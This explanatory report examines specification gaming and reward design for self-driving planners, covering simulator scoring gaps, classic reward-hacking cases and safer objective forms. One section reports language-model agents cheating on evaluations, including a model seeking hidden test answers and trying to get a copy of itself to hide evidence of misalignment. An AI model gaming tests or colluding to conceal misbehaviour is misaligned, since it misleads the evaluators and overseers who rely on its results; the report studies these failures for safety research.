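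In NAVSIM, a *tracking controller* steers and accelerates the simulated car to follow the plan as closely as it can, and the score depends on the car's motion rather than on the plan itself. The controller smooths out much of the abrupt motion in the plan. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues removed about 70% of the heading jitter from DiffusionDriveV2's plans, the average score changed by less than 0.01.

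To test whether this matters over several planning cycles, Zhu and colleagues used WorldEngine, a simulator that gives the planner new camera images every half-second for four seconds. They chose 288 scenes from a set in which another planner had done badly. They ran two versions of the test, which differed only in how the car was moved. In one, a tracking controller drove the car. In the other, called *playback*, the simulator moved the car to the exact position and speed that the plan gave for half a second later.

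| Planner | PDM Score with tracking controller | PDM Score with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Reinforcement learning improved all four planners with the tracking controller but made the first three much worse with playback. The number of scenes, out of 288, in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 after training with playback, while it fell from 66 to 27 with the tracking controller.

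The difference seems to build up as the car replans. Under playback, the speed in one plan becomes the starting speed for the next. Suppose the car is travelling at 7 metres per second and its plan has it slowing to 6 in half a second. Before it slows, the planner replaces this plan with one that has it travelling at 8.2 at that moment, so the car speeds up by 1.2 instead of slowing by 1. If this happens in every cycle, the car keeps accelerating even though each plan has it slowing down soon.

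Qwen-Drive behaved much like this after reinforcement learning. In an earlier set of playback tests on nearly the same scenes, 83% of its plans had the car slowing between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan set a higher speed for the same moment, by an average of 2.2 metres per second. All seven revisions raised the planned speed in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with only one scene before the training. In one case, the car accelerated from 18 to 62 km/h in four seconds and left the road at a junction.

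With the tracking controller, the average upward revision was only 0.6 metres per second. The controller probably dampens each planned speed increase, so the car starts the next cycle closer to its previous speed and the planner has a smaller increase to add to. A further test supports the view that replanning matters. When Zhu and colleagues had the car follow Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the score by only about 0.005.

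Zhu and colleagues do not claim to have proved this explanation. They did not isolate which of the smoothed-out movements causes the problem, or show that the planners learned to make erratic requests because the controller masked them. After training, Qwen-Drive's simulated car in NAVSIM actually followed its plans slightly more closely than before. They also tested only one finished version of each planner, in short scenes where other road users did not react, so the results may not carry over to real traffic.

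Real cars have a controller between the planner and the wheels, so the results with the tracking controller are probably more relevant to the road than those with playback. Zhu and colleagues point out that there is nothing wrong with a planner and a controller that work well together. But a developer who trained a planner with one controller could not assume that it would drive as well with another. A more responsive controller would track abrupt plans more accurately, which could make the car behave more like it did with playback.

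### Checks for a score used in training

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers examine a score before training on it to find out which behaviour it leaves out, which different movements receive the same score and how the controller changes the planned motion. Developers can test for a gap with a controlled change, such as the sideways shift in the wrong-way experiment. This requires no training and can reveal the gap before a planner learns to exploit it, but somebody has to suspect the gap first.

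Developers should report the measured jerk or acceleration as well as the share of trajectories that passed. They should report progress alongside the gates, because a planner like NoRD can raise its progress subscore without driving further in the scenes it already passed. They should also test whether an improvement persists under repeated replanning and with a different controller. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who change the score to repeat the checks and confirm that training on the new version produces better driving.

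### A reward based on human ratings

Scores based on human judgement can have similar gaps. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found two in the *rater feedback score*, which is used in a benchmark made from Waymo's recordings. Human raters grade up to three possible trajectories for a scene, and a planner's trajectory earns points for being close to a highly rated one.

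The standard score compares positions only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a trajectory can wander between those times without losing points. The score also uses whichever rated trajectory gives the planner the most points. Lu and colleagues expected that a planner could exploit this by learning to match the easiest of the highly rated trajectories in the training scenes.

They therefore changed the reward for training. It compares positions at every second from 1 to 5, and it replaces the maximum with a weighted sum over all the rated trajectories:

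$$\tilde{R}_a = \sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\; y_p\, d_{p,a}$$

Here $y_p$ is the rating of trajectory $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ measures how close the planner's trajectory is to $p$ at time $a$. The setting $\tau$ determines how strongly the sum favours high ratings. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner cannot change them by moving closer to one trajectory.

Suppose the raters gave braking a 9 and continuing a 6, and the two trajectories are far apart. In the standard score, matching either one exactly earns its full rating. With Lu and colleagues' preferred setting of 0.3, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29, so braking earns 6.4 points and continuing earns 1.7, which makes continuing much less attractive. But a trajectory close to both rated ones now earns points from each, so the sum could favour a compromise that is worse than either.

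Lu and colleagues trained their planner on 338 recorded sequences and tested it on another 100, using the standard score. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 7.696 on the test sequences.

| Reward used in training | Best score on the 100 test sequences |
|---|---|
| Standard rater feedback score | 7.990 |
| More time points only | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum only, τ = 1 | 8.147 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.130 |
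| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |

The standard reward produced more than half of the total improvement, and most of the rest seems to come from the weighted sum. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since Lu and colleagues chose the best stage of training using the same 100 sequences on which they measured the improvement. In a variant that tried only one type of manoeuvre per scene, the training score kept rising while the test score fell. Lu and colleagues call this a standard sign of reward hacking, but ordinary overfitting to so few training sequences would produce the same pattern.

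Adding more time points made no clear difference to the test results, but the standard score could not have shown the main benefit. It compares positions only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a planner that stopped wandering between those times would not score higher for it.

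## How these failures compare with specification gaming in other learning systems

Reward hacking, which Lu and colleagues suspected in their training scores, is also called *specification gaming*. Both terms mean scoring well by satisfying the letter of an objective but not its purpose. Knox and colleagues think both terms are unfair, because both imply that the learner is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed score. Two well-known early cases, both involving vehicles, support their complaint.

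### The boat that never finished its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect the aim and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

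The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Yet it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat could by completing the course normally. Longer training would not have helped, because the behaviour that scored best was wrong.

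DeepMind (2020) explains the boat case as reward shaping that changed which policy was best. According to OpenAI, however, the targets were part of the game's own scoring system, which the researchers used unchanged rather than adding hints for the learner. Similarly, developers who trained planners on NAVSIM's PDM Score used an existing score. The PDM Score has no penalty for driving against traffic, and the boat evidently lost little by going the wrong way.

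The closest counterpart in driving is a bonus that a car can collect more than once. Sisask and colleagues' simulated cars earn 0.25 points at each waypoint, so a route with 100 waypoints is worth 25 points. If a car earned those points every time it reached a waypoint, it could circle one block and exceed that total on its 101st visit to the same waypoint.

The agent in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) moves between street-level panoramas and receives early rewards once it is within 200 metres of its goal. Each panorama gives a reward only once, and only if the agent is getting closer to the goal, so the agent cannot collect rewards by staying nearby. According to the paper, a longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one. The paper's results count only the rewards for reaching the goal, which makes experiments with and without the early rewards easier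 to compare.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but deducted nothing for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Some later accounts, including *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), have it circling the goal instead.)

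Circling was rewarded because the bicycle gained points for approaching the goal and lost none for moving away. Suppose the reward is one point per metre of approach and the goal is far away. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets 100 metres closer during half of each lap and loses the same distance during the other half, so every lap earns 100 points for no progress. Riding straight to a goal one kilometre away earns 1,000 points about three times as fast, but then the points stop, whereas the circling bicycle passes 1,000 on its eleventh lap and keeps earning. Which a learner prefers depends on the bonus for arriving and on how much it discounts later rewards.

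Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simplified example in which an agent moves along a row of positions. Each move costs one point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds three points for every move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back costs 1, so each round trip gains a point. The agent never has a reason to finish, because it can always score more by making another round trip first.

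The repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, for instance a number that rises as the goal gets closer, and adds only the change in potential to the reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra points over a whole route equal the potential at its end minus the potential at its start, so they add up to zero over any loop. In Klassen's example, a step back now loses 4 points instead of 1, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any hints.

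Ng and colleagues prove that such additions never change which policies are best, but the proof doesn't show that the underlying reward is sound. If the underlying reward lets a car offset a crash by driving 1.5 km, the shaped reward does too.

A car that gained points for approaching its destination and lost none for moving away could keep gaining points by circling a city block, just as the bicycle did by circling its starting point. A reward for simply moving has the same weakness. Rowe and colleagues include one in their self-play training, though it is presumably too small to make circling worthwhile.

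A less dramatic version of the flaw also appears in driving research. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), rewarding a car for staying near the centreline helps it learn to keep to its lane. Combined with safety rewards, this can also leave the car following slow vehicles indefinitely, presumably because overtaking would briefly reduce its centreline reward and add some risk. The survey still describes adding such intermediate rewards, known as shaping, as useful in practice, as long as designers examine the side effects.

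### Loopholes in published driving research

A car stuck behind a lorry is a much less striking failure than a burning boat, and Knox and colleagues found nothing as blatant as the boat or the bicycle in the driving publications they surveyed. They suggest trial-and-error tuning may be the reason. A designer who sees a simulated car circling a block will change the reward before publishing it.

If so, we can infer little about the remaining flaws from the absence of spectacular cases. Tuning removes the bad behaviour that designers can see in the situations they test. It could easily miss behaviour that causes one extra crash every 100,000 km. Knox and colleagues also warn that a reward tuned in one setting may have unknown effects in another.

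They propose a test that doesn't depend on a striking failure. The tester takes a trajectory that contains the suspect behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the two scores. If the worse trajectory scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. For the car that stops on the motorway ramp, the car merges in the edited trajectory, and the lower score for merging reveals the flaw. Somebody still has to notice the behaviour and judge it undesirable, which was easy for the boat but is harder when a car brakes slightly late.

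### Cheating by language-model agents

The most recent evidence of specification gaming comes from language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to measure the model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

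METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task rules out. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model tried to obtain information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how the evaluators score such attempts:

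| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it could have completed honestly. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Driving benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. For example, a correction to NAVSIM's software raised Vault's score even though Vault's driving had not changed.

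The post does not give the cheating rate itself, and METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect it. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), similarly treats the cases in an earlier METR report as examples from particular tasks and test set-ups, not as estimates of how common such behaviour is.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for counts. It is a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks that take up to 18 hours each. Fourteen models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. Language models reviewed every trial for attempts to raise the score without doing the engineering work, and people checked each case included in the count.

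Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. In ten of these, programs returned stored public examples instead of solving the task, which the researchers consider the least clear-cut kind of attempt. Without those ten, the rate is 1.0%. Only eight attempts earned any reward, and setting those scores to zero changed no model's rank. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, 5.3%, and seven of its eleven attempts were on a single task.

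These rates could be too low. People checked the cases that were counted, but a reviewing model could have missed others, and Cole and colleagues left out 11 borderline cases. More importantly, they had built the benchmark to resist exploits. Before accepting a task, they had agents try to score well on it without doing the work, and they ran the final grading on a separate system that the agents could not reach. The audit shows that attempts are rare and mostly fail in a well-defended test. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, which concerns a different model, tasks and defences.

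Another result from the same benchmark more closely resembles the driving failures. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, the models' finished work scored 18 points higher out of 100 on visible cases than on hidden ones. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35 points. Most of this involved no cheating as Cole and colleagues define it. The agents had improved what they could test, much as reinforcement learning improved planners under NAVSIM's tracking controller while making three of the four worse under playback. Part of the gap exists because some hidden cases were harder. Two tasks deliberately tested transfer to new conditions, and without them the gap falls to 12 points.

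### Choosing from a list and searching without one

In the boat, the planner and the language-model agent, a process optimises a proxy that does not fully match what people want. The three cases differ greatly in how the optimiser can exploit the mismatch.

A planner that scores a fixed set of trajectories can pick a bad one from the set, but it cannot invent a new one. If the boat's software had chosen among 15 paths along the course, it could have raced badly, but it could not have found the lagoon. Engineers can inspect the set, and if every trajectory in it is acceptable in a given situation, a scoring error cannot make that single choice dangerous.

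A theoretical result supports part of this contrast. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Among all policies that may choose at random, this is possible only if one of the rewards is constant, and so useless as a guide. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. An invented example with the cyclist shows the difference:

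| Policy | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 10 | 10 |
| Overtake with plenty of room | 2 | 9 |
| Overtake too closely | 1 | 0 |
| Choose at random between staying behind and overtaking too closely | 5.5 | 5 |

The score ranks the first three policies correctly but misranks the random policy. A learner that switched from overtaking with plenty of room to the random policy would raise its score from 2 to 5.5 but lower the true value from 9 to 5. This is a danger for a learner still in training. A planner that always takes the top candidate would choose correctly, because staying behind is best by both measures. The theorem guarantees only that some safe pairs exist, so a particular driving score may still be unsafe for a particular list of policies.

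Replanning also weakens the protection that a fixed list gives. With 15 candidates and ten planning cycles, a car can follow more than 500 billion different sequences, which nobody inspects. If the list lets a car wait for one cycle, the car could choose to wait every cycle and sit on a motorway ramp indefinitely, though nobody listed that as an option.

Driving policies trained by reinforcement learning have more freedom than a planner that chooses from a fixed list, because they can develop behaviors that nobody specified. For example, Qwen-Drive repeatedly revised its own planned speed upward. Such a policy still acts only by moving a car, whereas a language-model agent works on a computer, where its actions may affect the files and programs that determine its score. Isolating the grader limits this kind of interference, much as a fixed list limits a planner. In the trials by Cole and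 colleagues, tampering with the grader never raised a score.

### When the system has access to the purpose

The boat-racing agent was trained on points. Nothing in its training represented the aim of finishing the race, so it could not have recognised that it was departing from that aim. The same is true of a planner that computes a weighted sum. In both cases only the designers knew the purpose, and they made the error when they translated it into numbers.

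A language-model agent receives its task in words, sometimes with explicit limits on how to do it. Some of the behaviour METR counted as cheating broke such limits, so stating the purpose more fully might not have prevented it. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

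This is reasonable evidence that such a model can sometimes represent the difference between the task's purpose and its own conduct, but it does not show that every exploit was deliberate. Cole and colleagues do not rely on stated reasoning to judge this, because models differ widely in how much of it they provide. They count an attempt only if its aim is clear from the commands themselves.

This difference affects what developers can conclude when bad behaviour disappears. Tuning a driving reward by trial and error may remove the visible loopholes and leave others that nobody has looked for. The planner doesn't hide these, so an engineer can still find them by reading the formula or scoring altered trajectories. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have detected worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved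 much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection. METR says that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

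## Whether other ways of stating the objective avoid these failures

The eight checks of Knox and colleagues and the advice on benchmark scores help engineers find flaws in an existing score. Other researchers have changed the form of the objective. Some rank the aims or forbid certain actions, some focus on the worst outcomes, and some no longer treat the written score as a complete statement of what people want.

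### Ranking the aims

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they used for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each *rule* measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* puts the rules in order of priority. An outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$, written $x \lesssim y$, under this condition:

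$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two outcomes by the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, the way a dictionary orders words.

If risk ranks above delay, no number of waiting drivers can outweigh the danger to the cyclist, and nobody has to choose a weight between the two. Ranking can also prevent levelling down. Endangering the safer person raises total risk, so a planner that ranks total risk above equality rejects it.

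A rulebook also doesn't forbid any outcome outright, so a planner can still use it to choose when every option is bad. Censi and colleagues therefore recommend rules that measure how severe a violation is. A speed-limit rule can count the time spent above 45 km/h, so a car that has to exceed the limit does so briefly. A collision rule can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which favours braking even when the car cannot avoid hitting somebody.

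The weakness of strict priority is that a trivial difference in risk can determine which trajectory the planner chooses. Two trajectories almost never have the same estimated risk, so the rules below the top one rarely affect the choice. If overtaking a cyclist with metres to spare adds a risk of one in a billion, the car will follow the cyclist for an hour instead. Li and Okhrin mention an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces the risk to each in that order. With such a ranking, a negligible reduction in one person's risk can justify any danger to someone lower on the list.

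### How a tolerance produces a cycle

An obvious fix is to treat small differences in risk as ties. Suppose the car can overtake the cyclist in a long, medium or short gap in the oncoming traffic, and the planner ignores any difference in risk below 0.005.

| Gap | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.010 | 9 seconds |
| Medium | 0.014 | 6 seconds |
| Short | 0.018 | 3 seconds |

The long and medium gaps differ by 0.004, which counts as a tie, so the medium gap wins because it saves three seconds. The short gap beats the medium one for the same reason. But the long and short gaps differ by 0.008, which exceeds the tolerance, so the long gap beats the short one. Each option loses to another, so the planner has no best choice.

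If the software compares the options one after another and keeps the winner each time, the result depends on their order. If it starts with the long gap and then considers the medium and short ones, it ends with the short gap, the riskiest of the three. If it starts with the medium gap and then considers the short and long ones, it ends with the long gap. A planner that compares its current plan only with slightly faster ones could also accept a series of small increases in risk whose total far exceeds the tolerance.

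Censi and colleagues prove that their ordering cannot produce a cycle. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $y$ is at least as good as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$. A tolerance that ignores small differences between pairs breaks this property, because two small differences can add up to one too large to ignore.

One alternative is to find the lowest risk on the list, keep every option within 0.005 of it and choose the fastest of those. This rule keeps the long and medium gaps and selects the medium one. But if the planner fails to generate the long gap, the lowest risk becomes the medium gap's 0.014, the short gap qualifies, and the car takes it. Removing the safest option therefore makes the car drive more dangerously, even though the car would not have chosen that option.

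Censi and colleagues avoid the problem in their rule for passing a stationary vehicle by building the slack into the rule:

$$\kappa(x) = \max(0,\ C_0 - l_x)$$

Here $l_x$ is the smallest sideways distance to the vehicle and $C_0$ is the desired clearance. Every trajectory with enough clearance scores exactly 0, so the planner can go on to the next rule. A similar rule for risk could be $\max(0, R - 0.015)$. The long and medium gaps would then score 0 and the short gap 0.003, so the planner would choose the medium gap. No cycle can arise, because the planner scores each trajectory before comparing them. However, the cut-off brings back the abrupt changes described earlier.

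### What a ranking leaves open

Ranking the rules can also still leave weights in the objective. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined into a weighted sum. In one experiment, they combined the penalty for changing lanes close to a junction with the penalty for turning, and changing the weight on turning changed the car's path.

The order of the rules can make a crash worse. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and can brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so it will hit one of them. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down. If collisions that would be its own fault rank as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there,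 because that vehicle is driving against the traffic and the car would not be at fault. The impact is harder than it would have been in the opposite lane, with the car still travelling at about 15 km/h by these figures.

These experiments show that the order of the rules changes the chosen path, but they do not compare the safety of rulebooks and weighted sums. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in about a dozen priority groups. They argue that the public should help set the priorities that concern safety and liability.

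A rulebook does not solve the problem of omitted harms, and adding a rule for one later can overturn choices that the designers have already tested. A new rule is certain to preserve the existing ranking of choices only if it has the lowest priority, but a rule about a forgotten danger to people belongs near the top.

### Hard limits on following distance

Another approach is to forbid dangerous actions and let the planner optimise comfort and progress among the rest. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the best-known version for driving, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof of safety because test driving provides weak evidence about rare crashes. For example, a system that causes one death per million hours on average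 has about a 37% chance of completing a million hours without a death.

RSS does not promise that the car will never crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it, and avoiding every such situation would mean staying parked. The aim is that the car never causes a crash. On a straight lane, this requires a minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

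The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case the formula allows for, the front car brakes at $b_f$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_r$. The formula gives the smallest gap at which the rear car would avoid a collision.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared. The required gap is

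$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ metres}$$

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake at 4 or more after its response time, until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay where it is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will not hit the vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle never reverses or brakes harder than $b_f$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently checks the model in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, and proves that no collision occurs along the direction of travel.

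This is strong evidence that the mathematics is right, but the protection depends on the chosen values. If the front car can brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap is 43 metres, so a car that keeps a 40-metre gap might hit it. A designer could assume that the front car can stop instantly, but then the gap would have to be 65 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, for the same reason regulators would need to set a maximum acceptable risk.

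RSS prevents the car from giving up a safe following distance to save time. It does much less for a motorcyclist close behind the car. The motorcyclist is responsible for keeping a safe distance from the car, and when that distance is too short, the car must brake no harder than $b_f$. Within that limit, the car can still brake hard for a tiny gain in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that they did not add a duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind because it could contradict the duty to brake for a vehicle ahead.

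### When no action satisfies the limits

On a road where all lanes run parallel, the RSS duties are compatible. The duty towards each nearby vehicle limits the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Where routes of different shapes overlap, the basic sideways rules can conflict, because the duty towards one vehicle may be to continue straight while the duty towards another is to follow a bend. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote separate definitions for such places.

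Unavoidable crashes are a harder case. RSS requires a car to evade a crash that somebody else is causing only if a manoeuvre would prevent the collision without breaching the car's duties to others. Suppose a vehicle pulls out and stops 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 72 km/h, with no room to swerve. If we ignore response time, braking at 8 metres per second squared reduces the impact speed to 32 km/h, and braking at 4 reduces it to 56. Neither prevents the collision, so the duty to evade does not favour the harder braking.

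Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, RSS permits emergency braking that only makes a crash less severe, but whether the car brakes in that case depends on the rest of the objective. A designer could therefore use RSS as the normal limit and apply a severity rule like that of Censi and colleagues when the limit can no longer prevent a crash.

### Limits during training

*Constrained reinforcement learning* applies a limit to the policy's average cost during training. The learner maximises its expected reward $J$ while keeping its expected cost $D$ at or below a limit $\eta$. A common method turns this into

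$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \bigl[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\bigr]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like the risk weight in the cyclist example, but the training procedure adjusts it, raising it while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit. The designer chooses the limit instead of a weight.

Li and Okhrin tested this in August 2025. Their ordinary reward gave 25 points for arriving and deducted 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so on its own it gave more weight to arriving than to avoiding such a crash. They limited Geisslinger and colleagues' combination of average risk, inequality and worst possible harm. They trained the policies in a simulator on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested them on 75 others.

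| Training method | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without the harm cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Harm cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit of 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Limit of 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Limit of 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Limit of 0.6, no extra practice on rare risky moments | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Limit of 0.6, no memory of earlier moments | 0.213 | 0.046 |

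With the full method, a stricter limit reduced the risk to both other people and the car. One test scenario closely resembled the cyclist example, with a cyclist ahead and dense oncoming traffic. The policy trained without the harm cost overtook the cyclist with very little space, while the one with a limit of 0.6 stayed behind.

The constraint alone does not explain the improvement. Without the extra practice or the memory, the constrained policies did no better than the policy with the harm cost in its reward. In the training runs that Li and Okhrin show, only the full method kept to the limit of 1.0. They report only one version with the harm cost in the reward, and a heavier weight on that cost might have narrowed the gap. The risks varied widely between scenarios, and Li and Okhrin measured them with the same formula they had used in training.

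A limit on the average cost can also be met when some drives are dangerous. If nine drives have no cost and one has a cost of 6, the average is 0.6, which would meet the strictest limit. The cost is still a weighted sum, with the dilution and levelling down described earlier. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects more generally that constraints only move the design problem from the reward to the constraints.

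If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the reward hardly matters, and the learner reduces the cost as far as it can. The trained policy does not check the limit on the road. In an emergency with no good option, it takes the action that training made most likely.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

A low average harm can hide a small chance of a severe crash. Suppose one trajectory has a 10% chance of a light contact with a harm of 0.1, and another has a 1% chance of a crash with a harm of 1. Both have an average harm of 0.01. *Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, averages only the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%.

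| Outcomes included | Light contact | Severe crash |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Worst 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Out of 100 drives on the second trajectory, the worst five are one crash with a harm of 1 and four drives with no harm, so their average harm is 0.2. The worst five on the first trajectory all end in light contact, so their average harm is lower. A planner that minimises the 5% measure therefore chooses the first trajectory, whereas one that minimises average harm over all drives scores the two trajectories equally.

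The result depends heavily on the size of the tail. When every trajectory's chance of any harm is smaller than the tail share, the measure is just the average harm divided by that share. With crash probabilities of around one in a million and a 5% tail, the measure is 20 times the average for every trajectory, so the ranking by risk stays the same and the planner only gives risk 20 times as much weight against delay. To change the ranking, a designer would need a tail of about one in a million, and forecasts of other road users are probably least reliable for such rare events.

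Protecting against the worst outcomes can also increase the number of injuries. If the light contact had a harm of 0.15, its average harm would be 0.015, 50% higher than the severe crash's. The 5% measure would still favour the light contact, at 0.15 against 0.2. Since $H$ is the probability of a serious injury, this choice would seriously injure 50% more people in the long run. It makes sense only if the severe crash is also much more likely to kill, which $H$ does not measure. A tail measure uses the same harm estimate, so it cannot account for any harm that the estimate omits.

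### The written score as evidence

A planner can also treat its designers' goal as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about that goal. It assumes that a designer imagines certain situations and writes a reward that works well in them. In other situations, the reward may provide little evidence of what the designer wants.

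They describe a reward by weights $\tilde w$ on measurable features of a trajectory, such as its length or the time spent on grass, and the designer's true goal by weights $w^*$. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\,\bigr)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ contains the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. A larger $\beta$ means more trust in the designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible goal. If several goals would lead to the same behaviour in training, the written reward cannot distinguish between them.

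This could help in the motorcyclist example. Suppose the designers tested braking only on roads with nobody behind the car, and their score gives the risk to people behind it a weight of 0. A weight of 1 would have produced the same driving in those tests, so the planner should plan for both weights. The worst case is a weight of 1, which gives hard braking a harm score of 0.024 and gentle braking 0.011. A planner that guards against that case brakes gently, although hard braking is better under the designers' score.

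Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world. The designer's training map contained dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava, which the reward did not cover. A robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that considered other possible goals and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it. The second robot also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings in the test. All versions had more trouble when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

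This kind of caution also makes a planner avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and a car could similarly refuse to enter an unfamiliar but safe road layout. They suggest asking the designer in such cases, which works better before a drive than in the last second before a collision. Their method also assumes that a weighted sum of the available features can represent the true goal. If none of those features relates to the motorcyclist, no choice of weights will protect that person.

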